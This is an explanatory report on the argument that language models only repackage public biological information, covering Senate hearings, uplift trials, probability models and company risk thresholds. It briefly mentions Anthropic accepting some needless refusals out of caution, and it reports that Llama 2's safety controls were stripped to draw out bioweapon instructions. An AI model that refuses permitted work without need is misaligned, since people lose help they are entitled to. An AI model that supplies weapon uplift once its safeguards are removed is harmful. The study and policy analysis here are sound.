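# The argument that language models only repackage biological information already online

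## The claim, its history and the terms it uses

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Since 2023, AI companies, governments and researchers in biosecurity (preventing the spread of dangerous organisms) have argued over whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. In almost every round of this argument, sceptics reply that the models learned their biology from public text, so a chatbot can only give people information they could already have found with a search engine, in a textbook or in a published protocol (the written procedure for an experiment). In this report, "the repackaging claim" means this view.

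The claim takes three forms, and some of the confusion comes from switching between them. In the strong form, the model adds nothing. The plainest official statement of this is in *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a white paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which the US Congress mandated. The commission wrote that language models do not significantly raise the risk of a bioweapon, as they provide no information beyond what is already on the internet. In the moderate form, the model adds something, perhaps a few saved hours, but too little to matter. In the policy form, governments have no reason to restrict language models on account of biology, because the added danger is nil or trivial. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued along these lines in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson*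 (2024), which treats early findings of little or no effect as a warning against regulating too soon.

These forms need different evidence. A single useful answer that no search would have found disproves the strong form but not the moderate form. The policy form could hold even if both were false, because someone may accept that models help would-be attackers and still think that restrictions do more harm than good. It also needs the premise that findings about earlier models apply to later ones, since evidence that 2023 models added little is a reason not to restrict only those models. Critics also reject an assumption implied by the word "as" in the commission's sentence, that only new information could raise the risk.

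### The exchanges of 2023

The argument came up in the US Senate in July 2023, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, testified before a Judiciary subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he said that certain steps in using biology to cause harm involve knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply those steps, and he reported that they could supply some, "incompletely and unreliably". In his view, then, models had begun to fill gaps in the public record. He was mostly worried that within two to three years, models without safeguards might fill in all the missing pieces. Senators had to take the findings largely on trust, because he described them only in outline and offered a private briefing for the rest.

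Two months later, on 13 September 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer gathered more than twenty technology executives and advocates for a forum that was mostly closed to the press. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safety controls from Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download and modify, and that the model had then produced instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a retort that people still quote, that anyone can find that information on the internet. This wording comes from two unnamed people familiar with the meeting, in a Washington Post report that the Press Herald carried. In Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg confronted about Meta's Llama 2 AI* (2023), two senators recalled a narrower version, in which Zuckerberg said that anyone looking for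 such a guide could find it on YouTube. Harris answered that no such guides come up there, and that even if they did, they would not match the model's detail and guidance.

Meta declined to comment to either outlet, so the evidence for the retort is other people's memories of it. In the text Meta did publish, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023), Zuckerberg agrees that Congress should engage with AI to support "innovation and safeguards". Of the two remembered versions, the one about YouTube is easier to check because it can be tested fairly quickly. The one about the internet is harder to check because the internet is so large that almost any claim about what is on it sounds plausible.

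Readers on the online forum LessWrong discussed the Business Insider story. One argued that if accurate instructions were already scattered all over the web, Llama 2 was hardly the problem, and that if they were rare, Llama 2 had almost certainly got them wrong, because Anthropic's far better models were unreliable by Amodei's own account. Another replied that instructions become much more worrying, even if they are already online, once nobody has to piece them together from different places and judge which forum posts to trust.

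*Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023), an essay published under a pseudonym that November, gives the fullest version of the sceptical case. 1a3orn followed up the citations on biological risk in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper about open-source models, meaning models that anyone may download and run, such as Llama 2. 1a3orn concluded that none of the citations gave good evidence that such models are dangerous. The essay proposes two tests that any such evidence would have to pass. The Principle of Substitution requires evidence that models can provide information people cannot easily get by other means. The Blocker Principle requires evidence that the lack of this information is a significant part of what stops people from making biological weapons.

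The repackaging claim rests on two premises, which are the reverse of these tests. The substitution premise is that other public sources can replace the model with little inconvenience. 1a3orn gives the example of gunpowder, arguing that there is no point in stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make it when an encyclopedia or a novel also explains it. The blocker premise is that something other than missing information holds people back. The example here is the atomic bomb, where the chief obstacle is refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. In 1a3orn's numerical illustration, if some other obstacle makes up 99.9% of the difficulty and lack of knowledge 0.1%, a model can remove at most that 0.1%.

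That arithmetic adds difficulties together like hours of work. The result is different if an attempt has to pass a series of stages. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of people who try get through the knowledge stage, and 1% of those get through everything else. One attempt in a thousand succeeds. If a model raises the share who pass the knowledge stage to 50%, five in a thousand succeed. Success is still rare but five times as common, and that factor would be the same whether the remaining stages stopped 99% of people or 10%. A severe barrier that the model can't lower therefore keeps the absolute risk low without making the model's proportional effect any smaller.

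1a3orn also criticized how the evidence was gathered, and even opponents came to accept the criticism. 1a3orn counted Anthropic's statements as "more than zero evidence", but nobody outside the company could see what they were based on. Experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous knowledge out of Anthropic's models, and 1a3orn asked whether they had spent as long looking for the same knowledge online. Researchers at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risk, had also run exercises with chatbot users but no comparison group limited to the internet. Commenters under the essay corrected 1a3orn's claim that the policy paper had called for a ban on existing open models; it had asked developers to assess the risks and be willing to hold a model back.

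SecureBio's researchers had anticipated the objection that everything was online anyway. They wrote that they had never claimed models provide otherwise unattainable information. They claimed that models simplify material for non-experts and spare them the search through many pages, and that this ease changes what people attempt. 1a3orn answered with a parody set in a world where effective web search arrived only in 2020. 1a3orn rewrote the researchers' paragraph, replacing the language model with "Google search" and the web with "print journals". The new paragraph reads just as well, but hardly anyone would conclude from it that governments should outlaw search engines. The parody counts against banning models merely because they make things easier. It doesn't support the strong form of the argument, because it depends on readers agreeing that search engines made information much easier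 to find.

One of the SecureBio authors replied in the discussion that followed, conceding that a group restricted to Google would have made the study more rigorous, and that without one the paper could not show that existing open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. But in this author's view, 1a3orn had misunderstood why people find models useful, which is that they are "basically cheap domain experts". As a newcomer to a synthetic biology laboratory, the author had rarely needed to ask how to hold a pipette, and had instead asked senior graduate students how to tell whether a step had worked. A model can now answer many such questions. The author also asked whether sceptics would bet that language models will have roughly no effect on pharmaceutical research or biology in general over the next three to ten years and, if not, what makes weapons research different.

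1a3orn conceded in reply that models might speed up laboratory work in a generic way, as Excel does, but denied that this justified restrictions. 1a3orn argued that a tutor who explains the harmful use of a technique is not much more help than one who explains the technique itself, which is ordinary biotechnology. Another participant guessed that more than 80% of the relevant laboratory questions are innocent in themselves, so closed commercial models would answer them as readily as open ones.

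By this stage 1a3orn was no longer defending the strong form, and hardly the moderate one, but arguing that all biology teaching provides help of this kind and that banning open models would not remove it. That is a serious argument for the policy form, but in making it 1a3orn changed the substitution premise without acknowledging it. The substitute for a language model had been a library, and was now another language model. Neither side had much evidence for the blocker premise. When someone asked what showed that tutoring, rather than manufacturing, was the bottleneck, the SecureBio author drew on laboratory experience. The author also argued that manufacturing may be less of an obstacle than people think, citing the spread of community laboratories and trends in automating and outsourcing laboratory work. The author granted that some hurdles remain, and offered no measurement of how much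 either obstacle holds people back.

Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, had by then made a more guarded case for models over search in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink 2023). Sandbrink wrote that a model, unlike a search engine, can combine knowledge from many sources, put complex material in terms that suit a non-expert, and point out variables that the user did not know to ask about. But Sandbrink also wrote that whether the models of the day were better than search engines at teaching such topics "remains an open question". Part of 1a3orn's complaint was that a policy paper had cited this article as support for a claim that the article left open.

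Sandbrink's historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. On one hypothesis, its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, did not grasp the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. He also failed at an essential laboratory step although he had the relevant protocols. This second failure matters more for the repackaging claim because it shows that having the protocols was not enough. Sandbrink took it to suggest that tailored help with troubleshooting might have let him succeed. A defender of the blocker premise can read the same episode as proof that skill was the obstacle, and Sandbrink himself noted that the cult had other reasons for failing.

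### Who has held the claim since

The biosecurity specialists Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) made a softer version of the claim in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They accepted that chatbots may make it easier for non-experts to reach knowledge with harmful uses, but added that "much, if not all" of it is open to anyone with "above average search capabilities". The phrase "if not all" allows that some of this knowledge may not be online, and "above average" excludes roughly half of the people who might look for it. OpenAI had described the same situation in the safety document it published with GPT-4, which Lentzos and colleagues quote, but had drawn the opposite conclusion. It considered the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" a key driver of risk.

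Their confidence rested mainly on the blocker premise. Living organisms evolve and respond to small changes in handling, so people need a long period of trial and error to learn to work with them. They argued that if this had been simple, more states and terrorist groups would have managed it. That evidence comes from a time when nobody had a capable model to consult while troubleshooting, so it can show only a limited amount about a world in which many people do.

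In December 2024 a group from universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two language model companies, Cohere and Mistral, published a survey of the research, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that access to information through the models of the time did not meaningfully raise the risk of an attack compared with the internet alone. They called for analysis of the whole sequence of steps from intention to release, in which gathering information usually comes early. The survey is now dated because the studies it covered tested models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. Its evidence was also narrow, consisting chiefly of two studies that compared models with the internet, one by the research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI. It quoted the congressional commission in support, and ITIF had cited the same three sources eight months earlier.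 1a3orn had mocked the other side because so many of its citations led back to a single experiment. The sceptics' citations also led back to a few sources, although the studies among them did at least have comparison groups.

By 2026 the strong form of the claim had lost some standing among people who write about the subject. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, called it "early skepticism" and warned against underestimating "the power of Googling stuff better". Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that typing one question and getting everything in a single answer is starkly different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". The remaining doubts are mostly about what stops people from carrying out attacks. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology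 pointed out that history records fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what has been stopping people.

The substitution premise was still in use in April 2026, when reporters asked the companies concerned about more than a dozen worrying chatbot conversations that scientists had supplied (The New York Times, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026). Google's spokesperson said that the company's biologists had reviewed conversations with an earlier version of Gemini and found the information publicly available and not harmful. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat had arrested a doctor over an alleged poison plot, and OpenAI's spokesperson said that, going by public reports, he had sought information already accessible online. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford instead distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from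 what someone would need in order to act. Her distinction concerns whether an answer is usable, and it would hold even if nothing like that answer were on the web.

All three companies also said that the conversations lacked the detail needed to cause harm. Google added that its newest models would refuse the more serious of these requests, and Anthropic said that it accepts some needless refusals "out of an abundance of caution". A firm convinced that its answers add nothing to a web search would have little safety reason to withhold them. The refusals show that the companies are unwilling to rely on the repackaging claim, but not that they privately reject it, since caution, reputation and legal exposure could each explain the refusals. The New York Times also reported that sceptics that spring still relied on the same two premises as in 2023, that the information is already on the internet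 and that making a deadly virus takes years of hands-on practice. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared the work to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. He doubted that an amateur could do it and worried instead about experienced people with AI.

### How researchers measure what a model adds

Researchers use the term uplift for the quantity in dispute, which is how much better people do at a task with a language model than without one. The comparison is with a baseline, the tools and help that researchers assume people already have, usually the internet. In a trial, researchers randomly assign participants to use the model or to have only the baseline, and the group with only the baseline is the control arm. SecureBio's 2023 exercises had no control arm, so they could not settle the substitution premise.

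Baselines also change over time. In 2023 "the internet" mostly meant a search engine that returned links. By 2026 Google was including answers written by its Gemini model in its search results, and an investigator told The New York Times that the doctor in Gujarat had used AI-powered Google searches as well as ChatGPT. Researchers who want a control arm without AI now have to block such features, which leaves participants in that arm with less help than an ordinary person with a browser.

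The participants and the type of task also matter. A novice has little or no laboratory training in biology, and an expert has graduate training or professional experience in the relevant area, though the exact definitions vary between studies. In silico tasks, such as answering questions or writing a plan, take place on a computer or on paper. Wet lab tasks involve handling cells, chemicals and biological samples. Success in silico may not lead to success in a wet lab, largely because of tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put in writing. For example, according to Transformer, reading every biology textbook would not teach a theatre student to transfer an exact volume of liquid without contaminating it.

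Sandbrink divides tacit knowledge further. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, like the muscle memory of using a pipette, and he expects models to have little effect on it. Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a protocol that nobody wrote down but someone could put into words. Communal knowledge spans several specialities, and no single person has mastered them all. Sandbrink thinks models might supply much of the weak and communal kinds. If he is right, the need for hands-on skill only partly supports the blocker premise, because some of what people call skill is unwritten information.

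Trials report uplift in several ways, and the same result can look large or small depending on which measure is used. Suppose that 5% of people without a model complete a task and 17% of people with one do. The difference is 12 percentage points. The risk ratio is one success rate divided by the other, 17 / 5 = 3.4. The odds ratio does the same with odds, which are successes divided by failures. The odds are 17 / 83, or about 0.205, with the model and 5 / 95, or about 0.053, without it, so the odds ratio is about 3.9. When the model helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the risk ratio, and the gap widens as success becomes more common.

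| Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Reading an "odds ratio of 4" as "four times as likely to succeed" is nearly right for the top row but badly wrong for the bottom row.

Results from small trials are also easy to misread. If two of 40 people succeed in the control arm and seven of 40 succeed with the model, the success rate is more than three times as high with the model. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time, and researchers by convention call a result statistically significant only when that figure is below 5%. They would therefore report no significant uplift, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding that the model was useless.

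When the outcome is a score rather than a success or failure, researchers usually give an effect size in standard deviations (SD). They calculate it by dividing the difference between the two groups' averages by the spread of individual scores. If people with a model average 6 out of 10, people without one average 5, and the standard deviation is 2 points, the effect size is 0.5 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the people with the model would score higher than the average person without it.

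## New information and repackaged information

People who argue over whether a chatbot only repackages the internet often have different kinds of answer in mind. The table illustrates five grades of answer to a harmless question, how to bake bread in a mountain town, where low air pressure changes how dough rises.

| Grade | What the answer contains | Bread example |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The content of one source | One recipe, repeated |
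| Summary | The common content of several sources | What ten recipes agree on |
| Correction | A judgement between sources that conflict | Two recipes differ by 20 °C because one assumes a fan oven, and the answer gives the figure for the user's oven |
| Inference | A conclusion that follows from public facts but that nobody has published | A recipe for this altitude and a rare flour, worked out from what each does to dough |
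| New result | A finding that takes an experiment | How the loaf came out |

The repackaging claim clearly covers copies and summaries, but it is less clear whether it covers corrections. When a model corrects a wrong temperature, for example, the right one is already online, so in one sense the answer adds nothing. But the wrong temperature is online too, and a reader who has found both still has to choose between them. The claim covers corrections if it means that every statement in the answer has a counterpart on some web page, but often doesn't if it means that someone searching the web would have come to believe the same thing.

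The claim does not cover inferences on either reading, because no page contains their conclusions. A sceptic can reply that the conclusions were implicit in the public facts, but by that standard a mathematician who proves a theorem from familiar axioms has added nothing either. Sceptics are right, though, that a model that only produces text cannot produce new experimental results. It can propose an experiment, but someone has to carry it out, and much in biology can be discovered only by experiment.

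The grades rank answers by novelty rather than usefulness, so a clumsy, worthless inference may rank above a summary that saves its reader months. Even if everything a model wrote about dangerous biology were a summary, sceptics would still need the substitution premise, that people could easily do the same work themselves. Two cases from long before language models show what this work can produce and how demanding it can be.

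### What people have made from public sources

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, introduced the idea of "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has published. His first example joined two sets of medical articles. One set reported that dietary fish oil changes the blood, for instance by making it less viscous. The other concerned Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. Some patients have abnormally viscous blood, and the changes fish oil causes seemed likely to help them. Anyone who read both could conclude that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but no one had said so in print.

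*Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's and found no citations or other bibliographic clues that linked the two groups. Researchers at Albany Medical College then ran a controlled trial with 32 patients and concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance of cold, as Swanson reported in a later letter to the same journal.

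A decade later, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, blamed specialisation for such gaps. Scientists cope with a growing literature by splitting into fields and reading within them, but the number of possible links between fields grows much faster than the number of fields. Doubling the number of specialities from 100 to 200 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. Swanson and Smalheiser listed seven examples of their own. In one, eleven indirect links suggested that magnesium deficiency might play a part in migraine, and more than a dozen research groups later reported such a deficiency or a benefit from supplements.

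The seven examples amount to less than seven discoveries. In the two about Alzheimer's disease and existing drugs, other researchers had already studied the direct link, so only a possible mechanism was new in one and a possible harm in the other. Several of the remaining examples were still untested in 1996, and the review does not count the leads that failed. Even the fish oil conclusion was only a hypothesis until the Albany trial. A new conclusion can follow plausibly from public facts and still be wrong, which limits what anyone could safely build on a model's inferences.

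Swanson and Smalheiser used software that compared the words in article titles from a medical database of eight million records and listed terms that two literatures shared. A person then decided which shared terms pointed to a real connection, a step that Swanson and Smalheiser wrote required "a high level of subject expertise". Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, reproduced the fish oil discovery and developed computer searches to support this kind of work. Computers of the 1990s could therefore already suggest possible connections, but recognising which ones were meaningful still took expertise. A language model might help with that step in a way that a search engine does not.

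The second case is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California ran between 1964 and 1967. The name refers to the worry that some unknown further country would be the next to build a nuclear bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know how far a few capable physicists could get with only unclassified material and no prior knowledge of nuclear weapons. It gave the task to two young physicists with new doctorates, and a third joined later.

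According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, the laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took almost three years and about three person-years of labour. The physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have given away that an idea was right. They designed a plutonium bomb, and after their final briefing James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

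A sceptic can draw support from this, because everything the physicists needed was in open literature and keeping the design secret had not protected anyone from a determined group. It also supports the blocker premise. The project estimated that making the plutonium would have required several hundred staff and about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, and the National Security Archive still calls access to such material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

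The substitution premise has less support. Every source was public, but turning those sources into a design took years of work by people whom Frank placed in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested that they could not. The designers also could not tell from the open literature whether they had succeeded, and had to wait for someone with access to secret knowledge to tell them.

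When the US Department of Energy released its reports on the experiment, its reviewers blacked out the bibliography, although the works in it were unclassified. Regardless of how the law treats compilations of public material, a list of the relevant sources would save someone repeating the work some of those three years. This does not show how much time a language model would have saved, and designing a bomb on paper depends more on calculation than most work with living organisms does.

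### Facts that a model infers during training

Swanson connected published facts by reading them side by side. A language model might also connect facts during training. One proposed safety measure is to remove dangerous knowledge from the training text, so *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) examined whether a model could work out a missing fact from hints left in other documents.

Their best-known test uses harmless geography. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, extra training on thousands of statements about a hidden city's distance and direction from known cities. They labelled the hidden city with a random number, added some error to the distances, and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no single statement gave the answer. They then asked the model which city the number stood for, without including any of the distances in the question. They tested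 five hidden cities, including Paris and Tokyo, and repeated the training ten times. On average, the model named the right city 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning.

In another task, the model saw only single input-output pairs from simple arithmetic functions and could then write down the definitions of most of them, but it struggled with more complicated functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared the two. The extra training worked better than putting up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt, although the researchers did not let the model reason in writing about those examples.

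A model trained on public text can therefore return information that no document in that text contains. But the experiment is much weaker evidence about biology. The model had about 5,000 training examples for each hidden city, all bearing on the same fact, whereas hints about a real laboratory problem would be few and mixed with much irrelevant or mistaken text. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake, because that would take far more complex reasoning.

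*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a newer study of related abilities, reports that models use facts stated in earlier training text to draw inferences about examples they encounter later. It also describes earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that other training text supported than from sources it contradicted. Those experiments are relevant to corrections because they suggest that a model can begin to weigh conflicting sources during training. It may not weigh them well, however, since a mistake repeated on many websites may look well supported.

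These experiments tested inference without written reasoning, which is the hardest way to do it. Newer chatbots can search the web, compare the results and reason about them at length before answering, which is much closer to what Swanson did. Treutlein and colleagues' doubts about inference without written reasoning therefore don't show how well current systems can combine published facts.

### Ten pieces that must all be right

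Most of the help in dispute is with getting many known things right, one after another, rather than with discovering new ones. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers shows why this could matter.

Suppose that a project needs ten pieces of knowledge and that one wrong piece ruins it. A person using a search engine finds each piece and judges it correctly with probability 0.8. With a language model the probability is 0.95. If the pieces are independent, meaning that getting one right makes the others neither more nor less likely to be right, the chance of getting all ten is the single chance multiplied by itself ten times:

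- With search: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.
- With a model: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599, or about 60%.

The ratio is 0.599 / 0.107, or about 5.6. Suppose that someone with all ten pieces has a 1% chance of clearing every other barrier, such as obtaining materials, having the manual skill and avoiding the police. The overall chance of success is then about 0.11% with search and 0.60% with the model. The ratio is still 5.6 because the 1% cancels out, as in the earlier example with stages.

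The same ten pieces would look unremarkable in a test that gave one mark for each. People using search would average 8 out of 10 and people using the model 9.5, a gain of less than a fifth. How far the two measures diverge depends on how many pieces the project needs:

| Pieces needed | All right with search | All right with a model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 2.4 |
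| 10 | 11% | 60% | 5.6 |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 31 |

In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn gives a very different picture, in which a language model removes at most 0.1% of the difficulty. Adding difficulties together makes sense for a rich and patient organisation, for which difficulty mainly means spending more time and money. If its project takes a thousand weeks and the reading takes one of them, a language model saves at most a week. The ten-piece model better describes a small group that gets one attempt and can fail at any point.

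The two pictures are closer on absolute risk. In the ten-piece model, the language model raises the chance of success by only about half a percentage point. Whether that is small depends on how many people try and how much harm a success would do. Over twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise from about 2% to about 11%. 1a3orn would also weigh this risk against the benefits. He notes that the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and argues that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh even a hundred such attacks. That comparison depends heavily on using the anthrax letters as the measure of harm, and it would come out differently for a pathogen that spreads from person to person.

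The factor of 5.6 depends on the independence assumption, which can fail in several ways. For example, people differ in ability, so someone who finds one piece by searching is more likely to find the next. Suppose half of the searchers get each piece right with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.61, which still averages 0.8. About 46% of searchers then get all ten right, because about 90% of the stronger half do. If the model helps only the weaker half, raising their probability to 0.91, the average is again 0.95, but only 65% get all ten right, so the ratio drops to 1.4.

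A model's mistakes can also come in clusters, for example when it misunderstands the project at the start and carries that error into every later answer. This changes the result in the opposite direction, because more projects end up with every answer right. If the model's errors all fell on the same 5% of projects, the other 95% would have none, and the ratio against independent searching would be nearly 9.

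People can also notice their mistakes and try again. If everyone learns which pieces they got wrong and retries each one once, with the same chance of success as before, searchers get all ten right 66% of the time and people with the model 98%, a ratio of about 1.5. Such feedback is a strong substitute for good advice, but how often it is available and how clear it is vary by task.

The most serious difficulty for the ten-piece model is that the few people who would have found everything by searching are probably also the ones with the training to do the rest, while those whom the language model newly equips may be much less able. If the first group has a 1% chance of clearing the remaining barriers but the newcomers have only 0.1%, then out of 100,000 attempts, about 107 succeed with search alone and about 156 with the language model, so the ratio is about 1.5 rather than 5.6. This is a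 more careful version of the blocker premise than "knowledge isn't the obstacle", and whether it is true is an empirical question about who gains from the language model. The calculation would change again if the language model also helped with the other barriers, because the 1% chance would no longer be the same with and without it, and so would not cancel out of the ratio.

### Compared with what?

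These examples compare the model with a searcher who gets each piece right 80% of the time. The same model would look more or less dangerous against a different baseline. If search engines improved until people got 93% of the pieces right, searchers would get all ten 48% of the time, and a model that got 95% right would raise that chance by a factor of only 1.2.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) analyse AI misuse in terms of marginal risk, which they define as the additional risk that open models bring compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps: identifying the threat, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, giving evidence of the marginal risk, considering how easily society could defend against it, and stating the uncertainties and assumptions.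 They applied it to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. The biosecurity study lacked four of the six steps, including the existing risk and the evidence of marginal risk. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but is insufficient on its own to show that open models increase the danger.

The framework's example of a model that merely duplicates an existing risk is one that provides biological information available on Wikipedia. The example is fair, but it is the easiest case, because the model only copies or summarises one well-organised site. The framework allows several baselines, including hypothetical ones. An open model might add a great deal compared with web search and almost nothing compared with a closed model that answers the same questions. Both results would be correct, so people who cite different ones can disagree without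 disputing any facts.

If the baseline moves forward with technology, a series of modest increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose that five successive models raise the chance of getting each of ten pieces right from 0.80 to 0.95, in equal steps of 0.03. Each model multiplies the chance of getting all ten right by only about 1.4 compared with its predecessor, so its developer can truthfully report a modest marginal risk, even though the five models together have multiplied that chance by 5.6.

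Researchers face this problem in practice when they set up a control arm without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. The researchers used device and network firewalls to block every language model tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines. Participants could read online forums but could not post questions or use email or messaging. Four of the 76 people in the control arm later reported occasionally using AI tools for help with the study, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

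*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) relied more on instructions, telling control participants to avoid Google's AI Overview by searching under the "Web" tab. The researchers logged all use of the models on their own platform but acknowledged that they could not rule out use elsewhere. Neither method removes chatbot-written pages on ordinary websites, so even a careful experimenter can no longer provide an internet entirely free of AI.

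Researchers can also change the baseline by giving participants source material. For one task in that trial, Zhang and colleagues provided the published paper describing the system in question. They noted that this made the task closer to interpreting a paper than to searching the literature, and probably reduced the room for uplift. Giving everyone the key source spares both arms much of the work of finding and selecting information, so a small difference between them is weak evidence about people who have to start from nothing.

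OpenAI has used two different baselines. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published in January 2024, reported a trial with 100 people that compared OpenAI's model with existing resources, meaning the internet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A fixed year stops the baseline from rising with each new model, but no one can measure that baseline directly any more. Evaluators have to reconstruct it by blocking AI tools, and the result shows how much AI has added since 2021, which may be far more than one new model adds to what people can already use.

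Anthropic's policy instead distinguishes mainly between known and novel weapons. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with chemical and biological weapons that already exist, and its higher CB-2 threshold covers help with novel ones. In July 2026 Anthropic said that it would treat Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September it judged more firmly that Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers directly only to vetted users, does have them, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2 because it could not functionally replace the rare experts a novel weapon would require, and said that it held this judgement "with some uncertainty". For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released later that month, Anthropic returned to the more cautious wording, saying that it would treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities.

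This split roughly follows the grades of answer. Somebody has already made a known weapon, so most of the help with one would be summaries and corrections. A novel weapon would need inferences and, almost certainly, new experimental results. In its September finding, Anthropic therefore accepts that a model can be dangerous even if it provides little or no new information, and rejects the conclusion that sceptics draw from the repackaging claim. The finding is a company's judgement of its own product, and a sceptic can reasonably ask how much of the reported help a good search would also have provided.

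The upper threshold has moved as well. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes how Anthropic reworded it. The threshold was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and is now about whether a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but under a literal reading, a model that made an expert team much faster without replacing anyone could meet the earlier description and not the later one. An independent assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, describes Anthropic's actual testing as covering both replacement and meaningful acceleration of expert researchers. It also says that the company depends on evaluations that take a great deal of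 human work, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

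## What freely available weapons manuals have and have not enabled

For about fifty years people have been able to get written instructions for making weapons, at first from mail-order publishers and later from websites. Sceptics can treat this history as a natural experiment, since almost anyone could get the instructions and mass killings with home-made weapons stayed rare. Most of the record concerns explosives, and the small biological part is hard to interpret because the biology manuals were so poor.

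### What circulated and how good it was

After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Congress ordered a study of bomb-making information. The US Department of Justice (1997) concluded that anyone could easily find detailed instructions for making bombs and weapons of mass destruction. A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications largely devoted to making weapons, the FBI's explosives unit had collected 48 underground ones, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. Some of the literature had ordinary purposes, because soldiers, road builders and farmers also use explosives. The survey did not establish how many of the instructions were correct.

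*The Internet* (2008), by Anne Stenersen of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, examines training material on websites sympathetic to al-Qaeda. By late 2004, one collection held about 300 Arabic documents, or some 10,000 pages, and its homepage had counted more than 390,000 visits by April 2007. Nearly all the manuals she saw came from open sources, including US Army field manuals and older collections of bomb recipes. Sympathisers copied texts from one another, often without naming an author, and a manual that looked new could be an old one with a new design.

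Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons took up a very small share of this literature, and the material on biological and nuclear weapons was often unreliable. Volunteers compiled manuals from web pages without the knowledge to check them, and some of the results were totally wrong. Other forum members knew no more than the compilers, so often nobody pointed out the mistakes. One enthusiast wrote nearly 800 pages on nuclear weapons after what he said were two years of studying the subject on the internet. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also worked from public sources, for almost three years, but they had doctorates and could write to a committee of experts.

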